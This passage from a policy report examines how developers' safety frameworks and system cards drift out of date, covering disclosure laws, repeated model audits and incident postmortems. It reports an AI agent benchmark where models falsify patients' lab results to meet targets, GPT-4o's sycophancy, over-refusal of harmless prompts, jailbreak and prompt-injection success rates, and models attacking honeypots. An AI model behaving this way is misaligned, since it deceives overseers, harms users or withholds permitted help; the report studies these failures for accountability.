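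Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account. But four of the eight had only two to four strengthenings each, so the comparison within them means little. The contrast is clearest in DeepMind's next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, where all six weakenings were silent under the strict reading, compared with two of the ten strengthenings. Zhu infers nothing about intent from this. Changelog writers may be proud of the new measures and describe them in more detail.

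### Changelogs and marked-up comparisons

Longer explanations of changes aren't always more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at over 14,000 words, but was less complete than DeepMind's 358-word account. Anthropic's account explained in detail why the company had loosened its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but didn't clearly identify 58 of 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

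| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
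| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

Zhu argues that itemising helps, because the strict rate tended to be lower where companies listed more separate items. The evidence is thin. The rank correlation is −0.58 across only eight revisions, and it shrinks to −0.13 once Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes.

The case is stronger for *redlines*, copies of the document that mark every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for several revisions, and Zhu traced the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full. Six of its fifteen marked passages were editorial, and the other nine contained all five material changes. Anthropic also described the revision in a changelog and a version history. Someone who read only those would have missed one of the five changes, a new rule about which internal models a risk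 report must cover. They would have learned that Anthropic had changed how it uses internal feedback on those reports, but not what the change was.

The redline did better because software compares the two texts and marks every difference, while whoever writes a changelog has to remember each change and think it worth mentioning. Its perfect score is partly true by definition, since a complete redline can't omit anything. The reader still has to work out which edits matter. For the two changes that the prose accounts left unclear, nothing Anthropic published indicated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A reader can get through fifteen marked passages in a few minutes, but version 3.0 restructured the whole policy, so a redline of it would probably have had marks on nearly every page. Anthropic didn't publish one for that revision.

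Anyone who has both versions can produce a redline, so keeping old versions public may matter as much as publishing the comparison. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the site that hosts it. Companies had also replaced nine framework files without changing the version label, so a citation that gives only the label could refer to either text. Most of those edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 narrowed the scope of the whole framework. The original covered models that match the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them.

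Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. He adds that a redline would automatically satisfy this duty, but this conflicts with his finding that redlines don't show the direction. A company would need to publish both a redline and a list. The list would still depend on the company's view of what is material, but readers could check it against the redline.

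### Legal duties to explain an edit

Deleting a promise from a framework can now change a company's legal obligations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. If the email filter's developer were covered, its promise to test in twenty languages would be enforceable as long as it stayed in the framework.

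SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and to publish any materially modified version within 30 days, with a justification. It doesn't define a material modification or require a list of changes. A company that had promised to test in twenty languages could drop that promise and comply by publishing the new text with a paragraph on why a more flexible testing policy is better, without saying what it had removed.

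The European Union's rules are somewhat stricter. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess their framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. They must check both whether the framework suits their models and whether they have followed it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Signatories must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models,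 within five business days.

The duty to describe "how" the framework changed goes further than California's requirement to justify changes, but it doesn't clearly require an entry for every commitment. Microsoft's line about adjusting its update cadence might well satisfy it. The AI Office can identify changes more easily than the public can, because it receives successive unredacted versions and can compare them.

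According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes the act's duties as much like California's, with a yearly review and a published justification for material changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

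Zhu compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect and found no sign that companies had become clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, particularly since three of the five later ones were by companies with none in the earlier group.

### Legal duties to reassess a changed model

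The duties above concern the text of the framework, so a company can meet them without running any tests. Rules about changed models can require new testing, and the EU Code's are the most demanding.

A signatory has to give the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time it releases a model. The report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and describe the safety measures and their limitations. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something such as further training, access to new tools or a serious incident has materially undermined the explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company has to complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It needn't repeat parts of the earlier assessment that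 are still appropriate.

The Code also requires a company to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month. These regular updates could catch gradual drift, in which no single change to the model is large enough to call for a new assessment.

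These rules would apply to a classifier that keeps a model from helping to make biological weapons, if the company relies on it to argue that the model is safe enough. If the company replaced the underlying model and the classifier's catch rate fell from 90% to 78%, the company would have to reassess the risk before release and correct the catch rate stated in its report. The rules probably wouldn't cover the email filter, because a leaked inbox rarely amounts to one of the large-scale dangers the Code focuses on, such as weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

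The public might not see the correction in either case. Companies have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the safety measures, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include their limitations.

Businesses that build on a model have a better way to get this information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) applies to a wider range of models, though it exempts many open-source ones. Signatories must update their documentation when they release a new version of a model, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model first went on the market. Businesses building on the model can ask for further information they need to understand its limitations, and should normally get an answer within 14 days.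 These rules don't require the developer to test whether the limitations it has already stated are still accurate.

California's requirement for modified models is looser than the EU's. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, at or before release. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework. But that same framework determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report, so a developer could describe most of its updates as minor and rarely publish new assessments. SB 53 therefore requires retesting mainly where a company has committed to it, and companies can revise those commitments.

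### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

That exception probably protects many claims that were true when made but became false through drift. If a company accurately reported a 90% catch rate in March and an update lowered the rate to 78% in June, SB 53 does not separately require the company to correct the March statement. The text is unclear on whether keeping an outdated claim on a website counts as making a false statement. A company that repeated the 90% figure after seeing the June results would have a much weaker defence.

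The ban is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most of what a system card covers, such as how a model responds to a user in distress or how often an email assistant follows hidden instructions, is well below that level.

General consumer protection law can apply to these everyday claims. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents and testify. These powers don't set a timetable for updating a card, but they give developers a reason to check what they have told customers about their safeguards, including in documents that no AI law covers.

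### Independent audits

Under all of these laws, developers mostly decide for themselves whether a change is material and whether a statement is still accurate. Illinois has added an outside check. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader regulatory shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

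The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. The audit covers compliance with the act's main safety duties, which include following the company's own framework, explaining material changes to it and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

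The bill requires auditors to have technical expertise but doesn't require them to run tests on the model. An auditor could confirm that a company carried out the evaluations it promised without checking whether the published results still hold for the current system. An auditor who looked only at the latest framework would also miss any promise the company had quietly dropped. The bill gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, so they could ask for the previous version and compare the two.

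## What repeated tests of deployed models find

Anyone can check whether a published claim about a model still holds, without the developer's help, by sending the model a fixed set of inputs, saving the answers, and sending the same inputs again months later. If the answers have changed but the model's name has not, the underlying system has probably changed. If the developer has withdrawn the model, testing its successor shows what customers who switched are now getting.

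A difference between two rounds of testing counts as drift only if it is larger than chance would produce. Models often answer the same question differently each time, and when a second model grades the answers, it also makes mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and any larger difference shows how much apparent drift is noise.

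### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 became more likely to refuse. Of 100 sensitive questions that it wasn't supposed to answer directly, it answered 21 in March and 5 in June. When the researchers added a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. They had picked the most popular jailbreak on a public list, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against that one, and other jailbreaks may have worked as well as before. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 2 of the questions in March and 8 in June, although a change that small could be chance.

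GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When the researchers gave the survey to the same snapshot twice, it changed only 3% of its answers in one case and 7% in the other, so most of the 27% was not random variation.

The study is better known for reporting an apparent collapse in GPT-4's mathematics and programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" while the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". They argued that neither snapshot could do the task and that only the default guess had changed.

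Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. The June snapshot labeled almost every number composite, which is right half the time on a balanced test. But the March snapshot correctly identified about 70% of the composites, far more than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and most of those have a small factor such as 2 or 3, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30.

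The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June snapshot put extra text around its code. With that text removed, about 70% of the June programs worked, compared with about 50% in March.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with the right prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a particular prompt. They argue that the study found changes only in behaviour. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The objection matters less for safeguards, because a claim that a model refuses certain requests is a claim about behaviour. The criticism of the prime-number test does apply to tests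 of safeguards. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, just as a model that always answered "prime" would have got one in the first version of the study.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports a longer test of whether an audit still describes a model a year later. This matters in places like New York City, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and lets them rely on the result for up to a year.

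Facchini simulated a venture capital fund. Each prompt contained a startup pitch and a founder's profile, and the model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The main pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same three countries. Each run used 5,400 calls. Facchini collected data on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026, using 248,400 calls in total.

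A year after the first wave, Facchini could repeat the audit on only one of the four original models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting service Facchini had used no longer offered DeepSeek-V3.1. OpenAI still offered the fourth, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, and Facchini sent it the same prompts as before.

GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years. On average, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than the others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. In standard deviations, which allow comparisons between models, this premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. It was 0.38 when Facchini tested again five weeks later, so it changed little over that shorter period. Founders with French names received a premium of 0.30 over those with White American names in 2025 but none in 2026.

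The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence for any one change. A joint test of all nine effects in the audit gave a p-value of 0.005, so differences this large would be rare if nothing had changed. But the founders had only 36 different names. When Facchini adjusted for the small number of names and for the number of comparisons, no single effect, including the elite premium, had changed significantly.

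The elite premium of two other models varied over just five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the study can't establish how much variation is normal. A null test that takes both samples within an hour could miss this kind of instability, which a tester might then mistake for drift.

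The direction of the bias was much more consistent than its size. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs that used the language-learning pitch, across models from five companies. In October 2026, Facchini gave six models six different pitches each. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Version drift, product drift and expiring evidence

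Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited model can change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves the model, for example its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026 when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In *product drift*, the provider assigns the name to a different model or withdraws the model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`.

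Facchini's theory of *evidence anchoring* holds that how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes, so it knows when to repeat the audit. When a company buys access through an API instead, a result about one model can become outdated without the company noticing, though a finding about the whole class may remain true.

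Language models favoured founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but a 2025 report that put the premium at 0.47 would have been wrong about GPT-4.1 in 2026. It would have been further off for most of the newer models, whose premiums ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two waves, so those results can illustrate but not confirm it. It is also hard to apply in advance, because an auditor learns that a property belongs to a class by finding it in many models, including later ones. Even then, the next release could be an exception.

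A bias can also change form between model versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,400 more. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,400. A regulator who tracked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by two-thirds.

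Facchini also read the documentation and terms of the five model providers and the hosting service. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare policy with practice for two companies, and both gave less notice than they had stated. OpenAI's policy was six months, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in three months. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Mistral also gave three months instead of six.

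Facchini recommends that every API response identify the model version, and recommends a new audit whenever the model changes. This would have revealed Google's redirect. It might not reveal version drift, because Claude Fable 5.1 reported the same version in September and October even though its elite premium had changed.

### What a bias audit can say about safeguards

Facchini did not test safeguards, and the half of the theory about lasting findings may not apply to them. The elite premium probably comes from training data that all the companies share, and they may never have tried to remove it. Each company builds and adjusts its safeguards deliberately, so there is less reason to expect them to behave alike across companies or stay the same between releases.

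The finding that results expire carries over more easily, because a provider can change filters and default settings without changing the product's name. The hypothetical email filter's 90% catch rate describes one system on one date, as GPT-4.1's premium did. The audit also gives some reason to think that numbers go out of date sooner than general statements. "The filter catches fewer attacks in other languages" might still be true after "the filter catches 50% of attacks in other languages" has become false. But the developer could make both false by retraining the filter on more languages, and developers have a strong incentive to fix the weaknesses they publish.

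### Comparisons of successive releases

Other researchers have tested safety behaviour directly by giving older and newer models the same tests. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, half text-only and half with images. People rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models.

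The overall rise in successful attacks on GPT models came from attacks with images, whose success rate tripled from 9% to 27%. With text alone, the rate fell from 30% to 26%. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may explain part of the increase.

These figures are less precise than they look. Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, so some of the change could come from the difference in raters. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of rates for the older models. The rates above match the changes the paper reports, and the other set would make the increases for GPT and Claude larger. The Pixtral comparison is between a small model and a large one, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a developer updates a model.

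*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet a target when nobody is attacking them. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or change the other patients' lab results. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to hit the target and another that only describes the target as important. Four AI models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken the rules, and the researchers used the median score.

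They compared nine pairs of older and newer models:

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
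| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The rate of violations rose in four pairs and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. The average severity of the agents' conduct clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare versions and warn against using it to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

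Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusals and harmful answers were fairly stable within model families. But they judged this stability relative to the differences between families, which were very large. On one set of harmless prompts that sound risky, some models refused almost none, and one refused 41%.

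Changes within a family could still matter a great deal to a customer. On a different set of prompts, Llama 2 refused 6.6% of the harmless ones, Llama 3 17.1% and Llama 3.1 8.6%. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the trend using only the first and last figures, which omits the rise to 17.1%. Qwen's rate stayed between 2.7% and 3.3% over three generations. With so few generations, their statistical test couldn't confirm that differences between families are larger than changes within them over time.

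The measured rates of harmful answers also depend heavily on which model judges them. One judging model found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1's answers to toxic prompts, and another found it in 1.12%. That tenfold gap is larger than any change between Llama generations on the same test. The judges agreed closely about refusals, so a developer can compare refusal rates from different judges with more confidence than rates of harmful answers.

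The three studies are mostly compatible because they covered different models and measured different failures: harmful answers to adversarial prompts, rule-breaking by agents under pressure, and refusals of harmless requests alongside harmful answers. Ford and colleagues' results also show the stability that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, since Claude had the lowest rate of harmful answers in both phases, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. Someone could have relied on that order to choose between companies, but using Claude's old rate for the new model would have underestimated the new rate by half.

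### Causes and disclosures

As with the email filter, an outsider who repeats a test can seldom tell which part of the system changed. Ford and colleagues couldn't trace the changes they found to training methods or moderation filters, because they couldn't see either through the API. Facchini can't tell whether GPT-4.1 shows version drift or product drift, since OpenAI could have switched to another model without saying so. Al Hasan and Biswas avoided part of this problem by running open-weight models themselves, so they knew that no hidden filter had changed between tests. For the same reason, their results don't describe a commercial product that has such filters.

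The answers also can't show whether the developer had already disclosed the change. The studies of successive releases compared models that the developers had openly released under different names, usually with new documentation. The rise in violations from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 doesn't make anything in GPT-5.1's card false. Only readers who assumed that the old results still applied to the newer model would be misled.

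A tester also has to search the developer's documents to find out whether a change was disclosed. Google recorded the switch from `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` in its changelog, so a tester who looked only at the model's responses could have wrongly called the change undisclosed. The GPT-4.1 case is less clear, because OpenAI warns in its documentation that infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no document that dated such a change between the two audits. The lack of an entry doesn't rule out a change, since most companies on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard don't flag safety-relevant changes.

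## What developers and tool builders have reported about their own updates

A few developers have published accounts of updates that went wrong, explaining what changed and which tests the change passed before release. Each account covers a single case, and several concern the quality of a model's answers rather than its safeguards. The accounts are still useful because a faulty change to a safeguard could reach customers in the same ways.

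### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were skewed too far towards pleasing people. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a *reward signal* (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

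The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

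OpenAI recognized the problem after two days of monitoring usage and feedback. It changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't mention correcting a system card. It publishes cards for big launches, and it hadn't proactively announced this update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The update contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Because the Model Spec sets out an aim, OpenAI could leave it unchanged while the product departed from it.

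OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if trials with users looked good.

### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

OpenAI kept the promise about limitations in at least one later update. Its system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced an older model in ChatGPT. The card reports that Sol did significantly worse than that older model in long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released the models because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online trials, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

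In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI had a warning before launch and released the update after reassuring results from users. It had better grounds in 2026, because those trials looked for bad responses about self-harm, whereas the 2025 trial mostly showed whether people liked the model. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of all conversations, so a trial could miss a moderate increase in bad responses. Readers of the 2026 card could at least see that the evidence conflicted.

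The update also left two different models with the name GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations used the August version, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, kept the July version. The August card tells them apart by month. Combining it with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July gives two sets of scores for Sol on HealthBench, a group of tests of health advice:

| Test (score adjusted for answer length) | July card | August card |
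|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The August card presents its scores as an improvement because it compares them with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. The August scores are lower than July's, but the newer Sol isn't necessarily worse. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting that customers use, and the health tests may have used that setting too. But a hospital that applied the July card's score of 60.5 for "GPT-5.6 Sol" to ChatGPT would have overstated the published result by 6.5 points.

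In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI likewise used dates to identify versions of GPT-5 Instant, comparing those of 15 August and 3 October 2025. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%. An older warning about how ChatGPT handled such conversations could therefore have become too pessimistic, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

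### Faults in the systems that serve Claude

A bug in the systems that run a model can also change its behaviour. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug lowered the quality of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to a small percentage of requests between 5 August and 4 September 2025, with a greater impact from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. The incident affected the Claude website, the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

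Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs and said it never deliberately lowers quality in response to demand. The log has no mention of a correction to a model card. The scores in Sonnet 4's card could still have been accurate for its weights, but for a month some customers got worse answers than those weights would normally produce.

Anthropic also had to revise the log. The first version, dated 9 September, listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models affected by the second bug, and Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later. An Opus 3 customer who read only the first version would have had no reason to recheck work from the previous two weeks. The technical postmortem, published on 17 September, covered three issues, one more than the first version of the log.

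### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. None of the changes affected the API, so rerunning tests there would not have revealed the problems.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster, and a message in the product explained the change. Anthropic wrongly expected users to prefer the speed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

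The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less memory of what it was trying to do.

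Anthropic missed this bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and its own use of the product. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. The company had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. While investigating the complaints, it ran broader tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

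Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public. Sharing a build matters for safeguards too, because employees who use an internal one may be checking a filter that works differently for customers.

### How developers revise their cards

System cards often change soon after publication. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and logged six revisions by the end of the month. One corrected health scores that had come from misconfigured tests.

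The log gives the date and reason for that correction but not the old scores, so someone with only the current card can't tell how much the score changed or in which direction. The current card lists 64.7 for Astra on HealthBench Professional. Vellum, an AI software company, had reported 63.4 in its article on the launch, so the correction appears to have raised the score by 1.3 points and widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. The log also doesn't describe the misconfiguration, so readers can't judge whether it could have affected other tests.

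On 9 September, OpenAI added limitations to Astra's card, although the model hadn't changed. OpenAI had tested whether models would attack decoy targets (*honeypots*) placed near very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In the revised card, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in such tests doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. The same day, OpenAI removed a chart comparing scores for another kind of behaviour "to reduce confusion". It recorded the removal in the log, but readers need an old copy of the card to see which comparison was withdrawn.

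Developers sometimes publish a model's limitations in the card for its successor. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol had resisted essentially all of one set of known prompt injection attacks and 91% of another. A passage dated 3 August added tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for new methods. The Astra card then gave results for 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. An attacker with 15 attempts at a task had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The July scores may have been accurate, but customers who kept using Sol would have found the more worrying 27.0% figure only in the card for a model they didn't use.

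OpenAI has also tried to check its published forecasts. Before releasing a model, it has the model rewrite the last answer in a sample of past conversations, then uses the results to estimate how often the model will break content rules in real use. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed this simulation too much. The new method's estimates for GPT-5.5 were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates, which supports the new method but doesn't show whether the old forecasts were right.

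Finding every relevant document can be difficult. Information about GPT-6 Luna appears in the addendum of 29 October, in an appendix to the Astra card, and in an October update that also covers GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI gives no date for most entries on its deployment safety page. It has also announced a separate hub for safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub was meant to provide ongoing updates, since system cards describe safety only at launch.

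Independent trackers can help, but readers need to check which pages they compared. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' web pages, found one sentence removed and two modified on OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 card, all involving links to other material. That page only introduces the card, so the comparison couldn't reveal edits to the card itself. It did preserve OpenAI's note that the company had added information about API safeguards on 24 April 2026, one day after publication.

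### Sangfor's guardrail

A company that sells a safeguard may have to update it much more often than a developer releases a new model. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a *guardrail*, a small separate model that labels conversations with an AI system as harmful or harmless. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Sangfor, describe how the company retrained its guardrail for new threats between April and June 2026.

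Sangfor's security staff learned about threats through customers, their own exercises and published research. Software also searched for conversations whose meaning was far from anything in the guardrail's training data, and when it found a cluster of at least 30 of them, it sent the cluster to the staff for review.

After staff confirmed a threat, AI agents wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples and selected those that best addressed the guardrail's mistakes. Sangfor then trained a fresh model on these and all previously selected examples. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process.

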